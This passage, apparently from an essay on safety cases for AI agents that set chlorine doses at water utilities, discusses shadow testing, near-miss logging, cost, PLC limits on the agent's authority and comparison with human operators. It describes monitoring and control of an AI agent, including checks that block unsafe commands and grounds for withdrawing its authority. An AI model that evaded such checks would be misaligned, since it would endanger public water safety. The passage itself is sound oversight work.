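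Replay will catch a model that has become much worse, but 300 recorded faults can show only that it fails less than one time in 100. A new model therefore needs its own period of silent running, during which the old one can stay in control. If the provider changed the model every four months, each version would send about 3,300 commands, and even a perfect record would show only that fewer than one command in 1,100 is unsafe. The top claim in the coding-agent example is too broad here, because it also covers any updates over the next three months, which nobody can have tested yet.

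A utility can't wait 10,000 years to check its safety claim, but it can record near misses and count the unsafe commands that its protections stop. Vyas and colleagues call for a log of every command the agent proposes, the information behind it, whether the check approved it, and the result. If the agent averages 10 unsafe commands a year, as estimated, there would be 16 or more in only about one year in 20. A count that high is a good reason to take away the agent's authority, even if no one has been harmed. The log should also record good commands that the check refused, since those refusals count against continued service.

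Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a problem reaches the last one or two layers of protection, or someone finds a layer broken. They say companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but companies actually report about two. If a utility punishes staff for reporting a bad approval, they will report fewer of them, and the agent will soon look safer than it is.

### Can a small utility afford this?

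Critics can fairly object that only a large utility could pay for all this. K-water, South Korea's national water company, spent $34.6 million to pilot and expand AI-run treatment (Shin, 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*). That is about $800,000 for each of 43 plants, though it also covers energy management, predictive maintenance and video monitoring. The AI uses conventional machine-learning models to adjust chlorine and other doses directly. K-water reports savings of nearly $7 million a year, so it could recover the cost in about five years. If a town that spends $30,000 a year on chemicals matched the percentage saved in the Korean coagulant trial, it would save only about $2,000, which would not pay for even a modest safety case.

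An agent with less authority needs less proof. Koelemij writes that risk comes more from what an AI system is allowed to change than from what it is capable of. Suppose an engineer shows that every dose from 1.8 to 2.2 mg per liter is safe at a plant in all the conditions it will face, and the PLC blocks any other dose. The utility then needs to test the PLC limit, check the engineer's calculation and make sure the agent has no other way to affect the plant. It no longer needs 3,000 trials to show that the model's doses are safe. The argument is simpler still if the dosing pump is too small to cause a serious overdose.

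Limiting the agent's authority also limits its benefit. If every permitted dose is safe, the agent can save a little chlorine, but it cannot respond to a sudden change in the river. Ordinary flow pacing with feedback may work as well for much less money. A small utility that wants help with storms could stop at the advice stage, where the agent cannot send commands, though the utility would still have to guard against bad advice.

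Utilities can share some of the cost. Adler and Klaes describe safety cases built from modules, in which a supplier makes claims about its component and lists the conditions those claims depend on. A vendor could show that its agent asks for help whenever two chlorine readings disagree, and each town would then have to show that it has two independent analyzers. The vendor could not do the rest of the local work, and according to Vyas and colleagues, collecting and checking information about the individual plant is usually the largest cost of deploying such an agent.

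### Are human operators held to the same standard?

Human operators also make mistakes, and they aren't required to complete 30,000 trials. Shin promises "zero human error" from K-water's system, but the AI can still make errors, and Shin gives no count of them in the presentation. HSE's figure of one failure in 10 calls isn't a fair benchmark for the agent's one in 1,000, because it covers only cases where a safety function depends on a person responding correctly, while the agent's figure covers all its commands, most of which are routine.

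The number of commands matters as much as the error rate. If an operator changes the dose five times a day and one change in 500 is unsafe, the operator makes about four unsafe changes a year. An agent with half that error rate would make 10 if it sent 10,000 commands a year. An agent that acted only when a change was needed might have both a lower error rate and fewer unsafe changes than the operator.

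Replacing the operator can also remove a layer of protection. When a person sets the dose, an alarm can prompt that person or a colleague to correct it. If the utility uses the agent to justify leaving the plant unstaffed, it loses the tenfold reduction in harmful events that the operator provided. Copies of an agent may also share a weakness, so a storm that hits 50 towns using the same model could lead to the same mistake in all of them on the same night, which would be unlikely with 50 different operators.

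In silent running, the agent chooses doses without applying them, so the utility can compare its choices with the operators'. For a year, both see the same readings, and engineers judge whether each dose was safe without knowing who chose it. If the agent makes fewer dangerous choices than the operators, especially during storms and sensor faults, the utility has a good reason to let it act within limits. Requiring the agent to be perfect could then expose people to more danger than letting it act.

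A utility should compare an agent with the best conventional equipment it could buy for the same money, as well as with its current operators. At Walkerton, almost any working agent with a real sensor would have done better than the staff, but so would conventional continuous monitors, which the well lacked.
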